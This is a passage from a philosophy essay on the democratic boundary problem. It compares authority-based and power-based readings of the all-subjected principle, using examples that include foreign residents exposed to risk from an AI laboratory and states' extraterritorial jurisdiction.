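# Subject to Authority or Subject to Power: Two Readings of the All-Subjected Principle and the Case of Foreign AI Risk

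## Who should belong to the demos, and what "subject" can mean

The all-subjected principle is the view in democratic theory that everyone subject to a collective decision should have a say in it. The principle is less obvious than it may sound, because "subject" has two meanings. A resident of France is subject to French law in the sense that its rules apply to her and the officials who apply them claim that she ought to obey. A hostage is subject to her kidnapper in the sense that he has her in his power, whether or not he claims any right to her obedience. Ordinary residents of ordinary states are subject in both senses, so for most purposes nobody has to choose between them. The choice begins to matter at borders, and it matters a good deal if an activity in one country, such as building advanced AI, exposes people in another country to a catastrophe. Whether those people are subjects,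 and so have a democratic claim to a say, may depend on which meaning is right.

### The boundary problem

Every democratic decision presupposes a group entitled to take part in it. Theorists call this group the demos, and the question of who should belong to it the boundary problem. In a state the demos is the electorate, and in a chess club it is whoever may vote at the annual meeting. Consulting the electoral roll cannot settle who should belong, because the roll only records whom the law currently admits.

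Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, objects to the usual view that the demos consists of the citizens, because governments write the laws of citizenship and can therefore choose who belongs. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 stripped Jews and Roma in Germany of citizenship and the vote. A South African law of 1970 made the country's black residents citizens of "Bantustans", small semi-autonomous regions that the government had created within South Africa. By the citizenship test, neither law made the state less democratic, since the remaining citizens could still vote. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck repairs the test by adding a theory of who ought to be a citizen. He argues that people have a claim to membership in a polity on which their autonomy and well-being depend. Beckman replies that reasons for membership, which include the stability of the community over time, differ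 from reasons for a vote and can conflict with them.

Voting alone cannot settle who belongs to the demos, because someone must first decide who may vote. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates this with Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a referendum across the United Kingdom, or in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would call either of those boundaries a gerrymander. Both can be sincere democrats. If they agreed to hold a preliminary referendum on who should vote in the real one, they would have the same disagreement about who should vote in the preliminary one, and any further ballot to settle that would need a list of voters too.

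In a pioneering 1983 article that Arrhenius quotes at length, Frederick Whelan concluded from this that democracy cannot determine which group should make decisions, because it is a method by which a group makes decisions and so presupposes the group. The political scientist Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected the problem. By 1989, in *Democracy and Its Critics*, he too held that democratic ideas yield no definitive answer.

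Whelan and Dahl concluded too much from the regress. It shows that no vote can settle who should vote, but it leaves open whether there are good reasons for including one person and leaving out another. Arrhenius separates democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal for judging decision methods, and only the method needs a list of participants before it can start. A principle of inclusion can be correct whether or not anyone has voted for it. Robert Goodin points out in a volume edited by Bowman (2022), *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, that giving up on principles altogether also creates a problem, because if nothing justifies the choice of voters, the legitimacy of whatever they enact is in doubt as well. The regress still leaves a practical difficulty, since somebody has to apply the principle and no earlier vote can have authorized her to do so.

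### Affected people and subjected people

Two principles dominate the literature. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to an idea about what democracy is good for: a person has reason to want a say in decisions that significantly affect her life. Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern statement in 1970 and began to doubt it almost immediately. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, recount his worries. Three people in one city may have similar stakes in its schools but very different stakes in its zoning, so perhaps each decision needs its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more influence over how the government spends it. And a friend of Dahl's in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should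 vote in United States elections because those elections affected his country so much.

The all-subjected principle seems to limit the electorate. Vuko Andrić, a philosopher who defends the principle in the volume Bowman edited, states it in a strict form: a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if she is subject to it. The "only if" matters because it excludes anyone who is not subject to the decision.

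The all-affected and all-subjected principles can give a say to different people. Suppose a state forbids its residents to import cut flowers. A grower abroad who sold most of her crop there loses her income. The ban harms her but requires nothing of her. A resident who has never bought an imported flower and never will loses nothing she cares about. The ban still binds her, though, and she would break the law if she imported tulips. The all-affected principle gives a say to the grower and arguably not to the resident, while the all-subjected principle gives a say to the resident and, on the face of it, not to the grower.

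The grower's lack of a vote would not make her losses irrelevant. Beckman stresses that a demos may still have to consider the interests of people outside it. *Who Should Decide?*, a recent work on the boundary problem, similarly distinguishes who should decide a matter from what the right decision is. The grower can have a strong complaint about the content of the ban without having any complaint about who voted on it. This will matter for harder cases, because the fact that a decision gravely wrongs someone does not by itself establish that the remedy is to give her a vote.

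### Dahl's shifting wording

Who belongs to the demos under the all-subjected principle depends on what "subject" means, and Dahl, whose work in the 1980s gave the principle its modern form, did not use the word consistently. Beckman collects the variants from *Democracy and Its Critics*. In one place people are subject to the laws when they are "compelled to obey" them. More often they are subject to the rules of the demos, to "binding collective decisions", or to the authority of the state. "Compelled to obey" comes at the end of Dahl's chapter on the equal intrinsic worth of persons, well before his chapter on "The Problem of Inclusion". The phrases amount to competing definitions, though Dahl may never have meant them that way.

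The tax law binds a tax evader who is never caught, and the state claims authority over her, but in any ordinary sense nobody has compelled her to do anything. A gang that makes a shopkeeper pay for "protection" compels her to obey, though no law or collective decision binds her to pay. If compulsion makes someone a subject, the shopkeeper is one and the evader's status is doubtful. If being bound by a decision is the test, those results are reversed. "Binding" also needs explaining, since a decision might bind because it creates a real moral duty, because those who made it claim that it does, or because the police will enforce it.

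Later writers mostly kept the loose wording. Beckman lists successors who speak of subjection to "political rule", to the government's "dominion", to "the legal system" and to the authority of the state. Andrić reports that theorists normally understand a subject as someone whom the decision binds or coerces, and that being bound and being coerced are quite different relations. Dahl's own later wording doesn't settle which one matters. In *On Democracy* he lists inclusive citizenship among the institutions of a large-scale democracy and reserves its rights for adults permanently residing in a country "and subject to its laws". A state both makes demands on permanent residents and can force them to comply, so a definition fitted to them can leave open which relation makes someone a subject.

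Two readings of the principle come from this slide. On the authority reading, a person is subject when someone lays down norms for her and claims that she ought to obey them because they were laid down. This reading develops Dahl's references to authority and binding decisions, and Beckman's theory is its fullest statement. On the power reading, a person is subject when another agent holds effective power over her, whatever that agent claims. This reading develops "compelled to obey", though theories of domination extend it well beyond compulsion. Everyday use of "subject" supports both readings. Warren, defending the rival all-affected principle, warns that people without a say are likely to be "subject to forces" over which they have little or no control, and people can be subject to such forces without anyone claiming their obedience.

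### Authority, power, coercion and domination

The argument between the readings depends on four ideas that ordinary speech runs together.

Authority is the standing to give someone a duty to do something by deciding that she must do it. When a referee shows a player the red card, for example, the player ought to leave the pitch. A usurper who issues decrees claims this standing without having it. The authority reading counts people as subjects when someone claims this standing over them, even if the claim is false.

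On the power reading, power is the ability to change what happens to someone or what she can do, with or without the right to do so. The owner of a dam, for example, has power over the people in the village below because the owner can flood it.

Coercion means making someone act, or stopping her, by force or threat, as when a robber uses a knife to get a wallet. It is only one use of power. If the dam's owner opens the gates because he wants the reservoir empty, he ruins the villagers without trying to get them to do anything. A version of the all-subjected principle limited to coercion therefore leaves out some very drastic exercises of power.

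A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if they never use it. A tenant whose landlord could evict her on a whim is dominated, however kind he has been so far. The villagers below the dam may also be dominated, even when there is no flood, if only the owner's goodwill keeps the gates shut.

"Subject to the state" is ambiguous mainly because a state has two kinds of power. The first is normative power, which is the power to create duties. Beckman takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the point that this power itself comes from rules. A parliament can change the speed limit because other rules make its vote count as changing it. When the new limit comes into force, every driver in the country acquires a legal duty, even before anyone enforces it. (Whether drivers also acquire a moral duty is a separate, disputed question.) The second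 is power in fact. A state has soldiers and money, and it can dam rivers and license factories, so it can change the lives of people to whom it has never addressed a rule. The two kinds usually go together, since a state's rules would soon count for little if it could not enforce any of them. But each can be exercised without the other. A government in exile may issue decrees to a population it cannot reach, and an air force may destroy a town without giving its inhabitants any orders.

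### Four cases, and a fifth

Andrić sets out four cases in which one state decides and the people of another bear the consequences:

- Economy: state A must choose whether to subsidize its metal industry or its timber industry. Because of international trade, the citizens of state B have a massive economic interest in metal.
- Religion: state A is deciding whether to demolish an old church to make room for urgently needed housing. The citizens of B hold the church sacred and regularly make pilgrimages to it.
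- War: state A decides to wage war against state B.
- Pollution: state A decides to build heavy industry at its border with B, and the wind will carry the fumes to densely populated parts of B.

Andrić observes that, at first, it seems plausible that A may settle Economy and Religion by itself, which favours the all-subjected principle, but implausible that it may settle War and Pollution by itself, which favours the all-affected principle. He goes on to argue that what is wrong in War and Pollution has nothing to do with who took part in the decision. He counts the citizens of B as ungoverned in all four cases. That is easy to accept for Economy and Religion. It is harder to accept for War if "subject" means subject to power, because an invading army has the people in its path in its power from the first day, whether or not it claims that they ought to obey. Pollution is an intermediate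 case, since the fumes reach people who cannot stop them, but nobody in A is trying to rule anybody in B.

In the fifth case, which involves the same two states, state A permits a laboratory on its territory to build an AI system that puts the residents of state B at risk of a catastrophe. Neither the government of A nor the laboratory asks anything of these residents. A addresses no law to them and sends no officials across the border, and the laboratory does not aim to change how they live. The term "exposed outsiders" will refer to people like them, who are put at risk by an activity in a state where they are neither citizens nor residents.

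Fung and Gray open with a similar fictional case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, Texas and the federal government let him, and some countries end up with worse storms. Because these countries have no vote, several send spies and one sends soldiers. The sulfur definitely harms some people, whereas the laboratory's system exposes the residents of B to a risk but may never harm anyone. The laboratory case also differs from Pollution, where the fumes are certain to arrive and A builds the industry itself instead of allowing a private company to do so.

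Exposure to a serious risk surely affects a person's interests, so the all-affected principle includes the exposed outsiders in the demos. Under the all-subjected principle, whether they belong depends on what "subject" means. On the authority reading, they seem to fall outside the demos, since nobody in A has claimed their obedience. On the power reading, the answer depends on what it takes to hold power over a person and whether putting her at risk is enough.

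## Subjection as being addressed by norms that claim obedience

Suppose the government of state A writes to the residents of state B and tells them to stay indoors while the laboratory runs its tests. On the authority reading, whether this makes them subjects depends on whether the letter is a warning or an order. A warning would give them a good reason to stay in, but nobody would be claiming their obedience. An order might make them subjects if some people thought A was entitled to give it. Beckman's theory explains the difference.

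### Orders, threats and incentives

Beckman compares two decisions. In the first, terrorists announce that they will set off a bomb somewhere unless the authorities meet their demands, which gives the police reason to evacuate likely targets and everyone else reason to be careful. In the second, a local stamp collectors' club decides that its members should meet only on Tuesdays, which gives a member who enjoys the meetings reason to keep her Tuesdays free. The terrorists' decision gives people much stronger reasons to act, but only the club intends its decision to settle what its members ought to do.

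He isolates this extra element by imagining that local thugs force the club's chairman to hold the meetings on Tuesdays. The members have the same incentives as before, since the others will still be there on Tuesdays. But the club has decided nothing, so there is no rule that members must meet on Tuesdays. A decision is binding in his sense only if whoever makes it presents it as something others should act on.

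He also distinguishes complying with a rule, which means taking the rule as one's reason, from merely conforming to it. A pedestrian who stops at a red light because the traffic has got heavier conforms to the rule without complying with it. Incentives can produce conformity, but a binding decision requires compliance.

Beckman also describes a binding decision with Joseph Raz's term "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Devon Cass's review of the book, *Subjection and inclusion* (2023), gives the example of a driver who would get to work on time if she broke the speed limit. Her wish to be punctual is a good reason to drive fast. Heavy fog might outweigh that reason, whereas the officials who hold her to the speed limit claim that she may not act on it here at all.

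Beckman argues that a decision can change what someone ought to do, even though it doesn't obviously add a reason for or against, because it is the point at which the weighing of reasons stops. A person who says she has decided to do something, and then adds that she has no reason to do it, hasn't really decided. This is convincing for decisions about one's own conduct, but it doesn't explain why anybody should defer to someone else's decision. For that, Beckman needs the idea of authority. A lecturer is free to reject a colleague's advice to give a talk next week, but an employer who decides that she will give it claims a right to settle the question for her.

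Reasons from an authority are also "content-independent", a term Beckman traces to Hart. The Tuesday rule gives members a reason because the club made it, and a Thursday rule would have done the same. Someone who claims obedience claims both that others should do as she decided because she decided it, and that they should set aside some of their own contrary reasons.

### Why the duty need not be real

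If authority is a power to give people duties, then perhaps someone is subject to a decision when she actually has a moral duty to obey it. Beckman calls this the moralized version of the all-subjected principle and rejects it.

He grants for the sake of argument that such duties exist. Harry Beran holds that people who accept membership of an association thereby agree to obey its rules, and Samuel Scheffler thinks that duties can grow out of valuable bonds between members. Neither source is likely to give every member such duties. Someone who joined the stamp club only for cheaper tickets to the national exhibition may have no significant bond with the other members. But unjust decisions pose a more serious problem.

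Presumably nobody has a moral duty to comply with an unjust decision, so on the moralized version nobody is subject to it or has a claim to take part in making it. If a parliament elected only by men passed a law taking away married women's property, the women would have no duty to obey it, because it is unjust, and so the principle would give them no claim to a vote on it. But the injustice is a reason for giving them a vote. As Beckman points out, people have often campaigned for the vote because they suffered injustice and thought, often rightly, that having a say would help to end it.

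He finds the moralized version circular as well. On that version, one must know whether a decision is just before one can tell whom to include. But many people believe that fairness itself requires including those to whom a decision applies. If they are right, one can't tell whether the decision is just without first knowing whom it should include.

The moralized principle does no better with states than with clubs. On Raz's account, an authority is legitimate over a person if following its directives is likely to help her act better on the reasons that already apply to her. A country's criminal law against violence may meet this condition while other laws in the same country do not. Few legal systems would meet it as a whole, and Robert Wolff thought it possible that no claim to authority is ever correct. If none is, the moralized principle would give nobody a vote. Daniel Viehoff suggests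 that laws bind morally when they come from democratic procedures, but then only people who already live in democracies would have a claim to democratic inclusion.

A defender of the moralized version could weaken it slightly and count everyone whom a law would oblige if it were just. But to identify those people, she would have to ask whom the law addresses, which brings her close to Beckman's view.

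### The gunman

At the other extreme, one could leave morality out. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal philosopher, held that laws are a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. The sovereign is the person or body that most of the population habitually obeys and that is subordinate to nobody. Being subject to the law would then just mean living under those threats.

Hart objected that Austin's theory makes the law look like a gunman. A bank clerk held at gunpoint has an excellent reason to hand over the money. One could say that she was obliged to do it, but it would be strange to say that she had an obligation to do it, or that she neglected her duty if she ran away. Beckman adds that a penalty, considered only as something unpleasant that may happen to a person, is like an ice storm. Either may keep her at home, but neither is a reason to think that she ought to stay there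 because someone said so. Austin's theory also can't account for the power to make law, because that power rests on rules that threats can't supply.

I think it is easy to overestimate what this proves.

Hart used his example to explain what law is. It shows that threats don't make an order binding, but leaves open whether people who face mere threats have a claim to a say. In *Who are the people?*, Dietrich (2023) sets this version of the all-subjected principle beside one from the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, which is based on coercion. Abizadeh starts from individual autonomy. Coercive threats put a person under someone else's will, and democratic theory reconciles this with her autonomy by giving her an equal part in making the laws. The threat in Hart's example certainly puts the bank clerk under someone else's will.

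To exclude coercion from subjection, Beckman needs a premise about democracy as well as one about law. His premise is that democracy is a method by which people jointly determine the rules that claim to regulate them. But he doesn't argue for it against the alternatives. He says his aim is to make the idea of subjection more precise, and that justifying the principle would have required engaging systematically with its rivals. Someone who thinks democracy exists mainly to restrain coercion will find little reason in the gunman example to change her mind.

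### Claim and belief

On Beckman's view, a person is subject to a decision when a de facto authority claims her obedience, whether or not the claim is justified. Raz wrote that a body has de facto authority if either it claims to be legitimate or people believe it is. Beckman thinks both conditions are required, and offers a case against each condition being enough on its own.

In the first case, someone asks a shopkeeper why the shop is closed on Sundays. The shopkeeper mistakes the questioner for a public official making a request and says that the shop will open. The shopkeeper believes the questioner has authority, but the questioner claimed none, and nobody can exercise authority by accident. In the second case, an employer claims the right to run the workplace, but no employee thinks she has it. A body that everyone ignores doesn't regulate anything, so it cannot be an authority of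 any kind.

The terrorists with the bomb do not make the public their subjects, because they don't claim that the public owes them obedience, even if they think their cause just. It follows that if an armed group starts to issue decrees and convinces some villagers that it is their rightful government, the villagers become its subjects, although the group is no more legitimate than before.

The claim must also be based on rules. The president of a chess club can exercise the club's authority only because its rules made her president, even if her charm made her popular. Beckman uses the term "normative system" for a set of rules that gives someone the power to make further rules. It can be as informal as an agreement among friends about how to settle certain questions. Cass notes that Hart required more of a legal system, which must also have rules for changing the law and for adjudicating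 disputes. On Beckman's account, therefore, scout clubs and chess federations have subjects, as states do.

Some legal philosophers doubt that a legal system, an abstract thing, can claim anything. Beckman answers that for his purposes it doesn't matter whether the system, the lawmakers or the officials make the claim, as long as someone does. Others ask why a regime that doesn't claim to be legitimate couldn't still have laws. He replies that legal language resembles moral language, since both refer to rights and duties. He also defends the requirement as a useful definition because it distinguishes legal authority from brute force. But under this definition, rulers who stopped claiming to be legitimate would have no subjects with a claim to a vote.

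### Dissenters

Beckman argues that people can be subject to a de facto authority without believing in it, because the conditions for an authority to exist differ from the conditions for being subject to it. An authority exists only if some people believe in it, but its subjects are all those whose obedience it claims. He reasons that nobody can fail to comply with a rule that doesn't apply to her. Someone who has never joined the stamp club, for example, doesn't disobey it by looking at stamps on a Wednesday. A dissenter who breaks a rule does fail to comply with it, so the rule must apply to her.

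Subjects need not be members, either. In some housing associations only flat owners are members, but the house rules cover the tenants too. The tenants should then have a say in the rules, however the association defines its membership.

It is less clear how many subjects must believe that an authority is legitimate. Beckman describes an annual meeting at which a minority gets its candidates onto the board by breaking the bylaws. If the other members deplore this but still accept the association's decisions, it keeps its authority over all of them. If enough of them conclude that it is no longer legitimate, it loses that authority, and there is no longer a presumption that they should have a vote. Beckman refers to belief by at least some subjects in one place and to wide recognition in another, so borderline cases are open to dispute. It is also a little odd that, under this principle, members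 who refuse to recognize the usurpers would lose their claim to a vote just when they probably want one.

### From self-government to a vote

A definition of subjection doesn't explain why subjects should have a say. Andrić, in the volume Bowman edited, argues that they should. He starts from the claim that democracy involves a people governing itself, which he takes to be a conceptual truth, and turns it into the ideal that a group of persons should be entitled to govern itself. From there, the argument runs roughly as follows.

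1. One group should be entitled to govern another if and only if the two have exactly the same members, because only then is it self-government.
2. Making a democratic decision over some people is a way of governing them. So a group should be entitled to make such a decision if and only if it consists of exactly the people whom the decision governs.
3. In a democratic decision, every member of the deciding group has an equal right to take part. So the group's entitlement to decide goes together with each member's entitlement to participate.
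4. Therefore a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if it governs her.

These steps establish the conclusion only for a group that already has the right members. If an electorate leaves somebody out, the steps imply that it is the wrong electorate, but not who belongs to the right one. The argument therefore also needs the assumption, which seems safe enough, that who ought to take part in a decision depends on whom it governs and not on who makes it.

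The choice of starting point is more contentious. Starting instead from the ideal that a group should determine its own affairs, and taking these to include whatever affects its members' interests, the same steps lead to the all-affected principle. Andrić argues against this starting point by returning to War and Pollution. Suppose state B has far fewer people than state A, and everyone in both states may vote on whether A should attack B. A's citizens outvote B's, and the war goes ahead. A still should not have been entitled to decide on it. Andrić infers that the objection to the war does not depend on who could vote.

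The conclusion does not follow, because a decision can be wrong for more than one reason. The example shows that giving B's citizens a vote would not have made the war acceptable, but excluding them could still have been one reason the decision was wrong.

Andreas Bengtson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raise a different difficulty. One vote among millions doesn't give a voter control over the result, so it doesn't make her self-governing. If the self-government belongs to the group instead, the group could presumably lose one voter and still govern itself. Andrić accepts that the self-government is collective, but holds that one missing voter does make a difference. Perhaps a group that excludes one of its subjects comes close to governing itself but falls short. Or perhaps self-government comes in degrees, and a group reaches the highest degree only if it leaves nobody out.

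The argument still doesn't favor the authority reading over the power reading. Andrić lets "govern" mean either binding or coercing, and he ends the paper by leaving the choice to further work. If governing means coercing, his four steps support Abizadeh. They support Beckman only if claiming someone's obedience already counts as governing her.

### Too many subjects

A tourist has to obey the law of the country she visits, and so does a passenger changing planes. Dietrich objects that the all-subjected principle would give both of them a vote. Eva Erman tries to avoid this by counting only people who are subject to a state systematically and over time. Dietrich finds the restriction ad hoc. If what matters is that a law regulates a person's conduct, then being subject to one law for an afternoon is enough.

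Beckman avoids the absurdity in another way, by treating the principle as a conditional presumption. It applies only to bodies that ought to be democratic, and even these should include every subject unless there is sufficient reason not to. So tourists have a presumptive claim to inclusion, which other considerations may defeat. But in hard cases, much then depends on what counts as a sufficient reason, which the principle doesn't define.

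Cass makes two further points. The first responds to Beckman's claim that a person can be bound by only one legal system, because each system's exclusionary reasons shut out those of every other. Cass answers that two authorities conflict only if they regulate the same choices. A chess player can be subject to both her federation and her state, since one regulates her chess and the other her taxes. Her own state doesn't decide on what terms she may enter a foreign country, so the foreign state could coherently claim her obedience on that matter alone. This seems right, since an exclusionary reason is defined as ruling out acting on certain other reasons, which need not be all of them. Whether states actually make such claims on people abroad is a separate question.

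Cass also doubts that every de facto authority owes its subjects even a presumptive say. The International Chess Federation regulates fairly trivial choices, and a player who dislikes its rules can easily leave, whereas a state regulates basic liberties and is very hard to leave. For Cass, subjection seems to create a claim to inclusion when it is "life shaping" and more or less inescapable. On this view, the case for democracy might be stronger in a workplace than in a chess federation.

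Beckman could reply that the federation may not need to be democratic, in which case his principle doesn't apply to it. But if it is exempt because its rules are trivial and its members can easily leave, then the exemption depends on what the federation can do to people's lives, which is a matter of power. A claim to obedience would still determine who is a candidate for a vote, but whether they get one would depend partly on power.

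### The idle claim

The hardest case for this account is when people claim someone's obedience but will never enforce the claim, and she doesn't believe them but others do. If nobody believes them, the case is easy. A man who proclaims himself king of his street has no subjects, because he isn't a de facto authority.

Suppose a church's bishops hold that baptism puts a person under their rules for life. A woman left this church decades ago and never thinks about it. The bishops still claim her obedience, and a million people think they are right to. On this reading, she is therefore one of their subjects. If the church ought to be democratic, she presumptively has a vote in it, but it is unclear why she should.

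One answer is that believers may shun her or refuse to do business with her because the bishops say she has broken the rules. That would be a serious complaint, but it concerns what the bishops' followers can do to her, so it belongs to the power reading. The authority reading needs a reason that remains even if nobody ever treats her differently.

She may have a complaint, since the bishops presume to settle what she ought to do without asking her. It is reasonable to think that people who give orders to others owe them a hearing, even if the orders have no effect. But the bishops could meet this complaint equally well by ceasing to claim her obedience, and she might prefer that. So the bare claim to obedience seems to support a demand that the bishops either give her a say or leave her out of their rules. A state can hardly stop making rules for its residents, but it can often leave out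 people who live far away.

### A checklist for the authority reading

The conditions can be put as six questions about a person and a decision.

1. Has anyone decided anything? Nobody decided that burping at table is rude, so there is no procedure in which people who live under that norm could take part.
2. Does the decision lay down what other people should do? A scientific council that reports which pandemic policies worked gives everyone a reason to believe its findings, but it doesn't regulate anyone's conduct. Nor does a private decision in Beckman's sense, even if it affects others badly.
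3. Does whoever made the decision claim that those people ought to obey because of it? Advice, invitations and mere threats all fail here.
4. Do rules, written or unwritten, give the decision-maker the power to decide such things?
5. Do at least some people accept the claim as legitimate?
6. Does the claim extend to this person? Her own opinion of it makes no difference.

If the answer to each question is yes, she is a subject. It doesn't matter whether the decision is just, whether anyone will enforce it against her, or how much she stands to lose from it. She has a claim to a vote only if the body in question also ought to be democratic and there isn't sufficient reason to set the presumption aside in her case.

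The resident who never buys imported flowers passes all six tests for the import ban. The grower abroad fails the sixth, because the ban is directed only at importers at home. The letter that orders the residents of B to stay indoors passes the first three and the sixth. It passes the fourth if A's own rules allow its government to give orders to people abroad. The fifth is harder to judge, because many citizens of A may think their government is entitled to give the order while nobody in B does, and it is unclear whether belief in A alone could make that government an authority over B.

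## How far a state's claim to obedience reaches abroad

A government can claim the obedience of people it has no means of reaching, so the authority reading does not by itself limit subjects to residents. States do make such claims, and Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius give two examples in a working paper in the volume that Bowman edited. By long tradition any state may try a pirate, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 prohibits anyone anywhere in the world from giving material support to terrorists. If such a claim is enough for subjection, the letter ordering the residents of state B to stay indoors could make them subjects of state A, and many existing laws could do the same to other people. Whether it is enough depends on how one determines a law's scope, meaning the set of people it applies to.

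### "Whoever does X" and "whoever does X here"

In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the most credible account of what it is to be subject to a law. On the simplest account, a person is subject to a law if she would be liable to prosecution for breaking it. "Liable" means legally answerable, however unlikely prosecution may be. Some laws, such as the law on making wills, confer powers instead of imposing duties, so a broader version counts anyone to whom the courts could apply the law.

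They test this on an imaginary Swedish ban on online betting sites, which parliament could word in several ways.

Suppose first that nobody *living in Sweden* may run such a site. An Australian bookmaker is then not subject to the ban. She would be if she moved to Sweden, but Goodin and Arrhenius compare her to someone who builds a house next to a factory that already gives off fumes. Tort law gives that person a weaker complaint than a neighbour who was there before the factory, because the newcomer could have built elsewhere.

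Suppose instead that the state bans everyone from running a betting site *anywhere in the world*. This ban covers everyone on earth, including the Australian where she is.

The third and most ordinary wording forbids anyone, wherever they are, to run a betting site *in Sweden*. An Australian who bases her site in Sweden breaks this law even if she never leaves Australia. So even a law of the form "whoever does X here" can apply to foreigners abroad, because a person and her act can be in different countries.

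Goodin argued in 2016, as Beckman reports it, that if everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it, a state must let all foreigners abroad vote on any law that it applies worldwide. His argument starts from universal jurisdiction, the right a state claims to prosecute certain crimes whoever commits them and wherever. All existing states reportedly claim it over piracy, and many claim it over slavery, genocide, war crimes and torture. Such laws put a legal duty on everyone, everywhere. Hardly any foreigners abroad will ever be tried in the state's courts, but they are still subject to these laws, just as a thief who is never caught is subject to the law against theft.

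This is awkward for people who prefer the all-subjected principle because they expect it to leave electorates roughly as they are. Andrić, however, thinks the principle gives the correct result here, because making laws for foreigners without giving them a say is a democratic loss, even if the need to punish torturers outweighs it. A state can avoid this loss by not making such laws. It has no similar option under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, which counts everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

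Andrić's reply fits the case of the lapsed churchgoer. It also means that the all-subjected principle governs both how widely a state may legislate and whom it must enfranchise.

### Reading the scope off the wording

Goodin's argument requires that the content of a legal norm determine whom it applies to. Most laws, however, don't mention a place. A criminal code may forbid killing without saying where, so read literally, it covers every human being. Since every legal system forbids murder, each of us would then be subject to all of them. But nobody thinks that a Norwegian who commits a murder in Oslo has also disobeyed the laws of Paraguay.

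The obvious repair is to read an unstated "in this country" into the law. But there are two places to put it, and they give different results. Let J(x) mean that x falls within the state's jurisdiction, C(x) that x meets the law's other conditions, A(x) that x does what the law demands, and O[…] that the law requires whatever stands in the brackets. In this notation, the working paper's three options are:

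- Narrow scope: for every x, if J(x) and C(x), then O[A(x)].
- Wide scope: for every x, O[if J(x) and C(x), then A(x)].
- Mixed scope: for every x, if J(x), then O[if C(x), then A(x)].

British law, for example, forbids driving with a child under fourteen in the front seat unless the child wears a seat belt. On the narrow reading, only people who are driving in Britain with such a child beside them have a duty. On the wide reading, everyone in the world has a conditional duty to ensure that, if they drive in Britain with such a child in front, the child wears a seat belt. A woman in Peru who has never been in a car complies without doing anything, but she is still subject to the duty and so would get a vote on the British seat belt law. On the mixed reading, everyone in Britain has the conditional duty, but nobody abroad does.

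Writers who noticed the distinction have favoured the narrow reading, because the wide one makes the electorate absurdly large. But the narrow reading shrinks the electorate at home. Britain used to require resident foreigners to register with the police, and on this reading only those foreigners should have voted on the requirement. Likewise, only polluters, and not the people who drink the water, would vote on pollution laws. The mixed reading avoids this problem and comes closest to existing practice, although it would still enfranchise resident foreigners.

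Goodin and Arrhenius object that building the territorial limit into the definition assumes what the principle's defenders were supposed to prove. This objection is fair against anyone who cites the match with existing electorates as evidence for the principle. It has less force against someone who thinks a state's laws normally carry an implied territorial limit, because that is a claim about law and could be right for reasons unrelated to voting. Either way, if a state has expressly claimed jurisdiction over the whole world, everyone satisfies J(x), so the mixed reading changes nothing.

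Arash Abizadeh and Akira Inoue disagree about the same point of logic, though they treat subjection as coercion. Abizadeh holds that border controls coerce foreigners, who should therefore share in deciding them. Critics object that the same reasoning would give foreigners a vote on domestic laws too, which they consider absurd. Inoue (2024) calls this the scope objection in *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle*. Abizadeh answers that domestic laws have a narrow scope, so a speed limit creates no duty for someone outside the country. A ban on entering without a visa, however, applies to people while they are outside.

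Inoue accepts the conclusion about borders but thinks the narrow reading is an implausible basis for it. He proposes that a person should count as subjected if she meets either the narrow reading's condition or a qualified form of the wide reading's. His version therefore includes at least everyone Abizadeh's does. Whether it avoids the scope objection depends on how many people the qualification excludes.

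### Reading it off the reach of force

Under another approach, who is subject to a state depends on whom the state can hurt, regardless of the wording. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1786 that a person is subject to a sovereign only as far as the sovereign has the physical power to hurt him. In the modern form that Goodin and Arrhenius consider in their working paper, a person is subject to a law if breaking it would expose her to the coercive institutions that enforce it.

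Beckman explains that international lawyers distinguish the power to make law from the power to enforce it, and that enforcement is strongly territorial. A state may not send agents to seize a suspect in another country unless that country consents. At first, this seems to limit the scope of a state's law to its own territory.

But a state can enforce its rules without seizing anyone. The Swedish authorities could shut down the Australian's betting site even if they could never fine or jail her. American courts have relied on a similar idea, the effects doctrine, since a 1945 judgment against the Aluminum Company of America. Under this doctrine, the United States may regulate conduct abroad whose effects at home create a genuine connection with the country. The government has used it against foreign bribery and cartels, and against foreign companies that trade with countries under American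 sanctions. The French bank BNP Paribas paid billions of dollars in penalties for violating the sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. American officials could put pressure on the bank without sending anyone to Paris, because a large bank can hardly do without access to American markets, and they could have frozen its assets in the United States.

The legal scholar Austen Parrish objects to the doctrine on democratic grounds. He argues that it makes foreigners bear the costs of American regulation they have almost no power to change, and that democracy should at least give a voice to those whose conduct a law controls.

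Beckman replies that costs can't be what matters. If a country raises its safety standards for workers, its exports become more expensive for consumers abroad, but it would be odd to give them all a vote on factory safety. He concedes that penalties are different, because the law requires people to pay them rather than merely causing them to lose money. But he denies that the bank's payment shows it was subject to American law. The bank had strong business reasons to pay, and, as in Hart's example of the gunman, these show only that it conformed.

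The reply works only for someone who already accepts the authority reading. On the power reading, the bank's reasons for paying make it a subject. Even on the authority reading, the reply is incomplete, because American officials, unlike gunmen, told the bank that it had broken the law and owed the money. To exclude the bank, Beckman has to explain why this claim to its obedience failed.

### Which institutions can settle the matter

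On his account, a person is subject to a law only if legal institutions can determine that it applies to her and no other legal system already regulates the same conduct.

Beckman first distinguishes jurisdiction from authority. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states may legislate about conduct abroad unless international law forbids it. A state therefore often has jurisdiction, in the sense that its own law entitles it to act. But every other state has an equal right to block such claims on its own territory. So a person can fall under a foreign state's jurisdiction without being subject to its authority.

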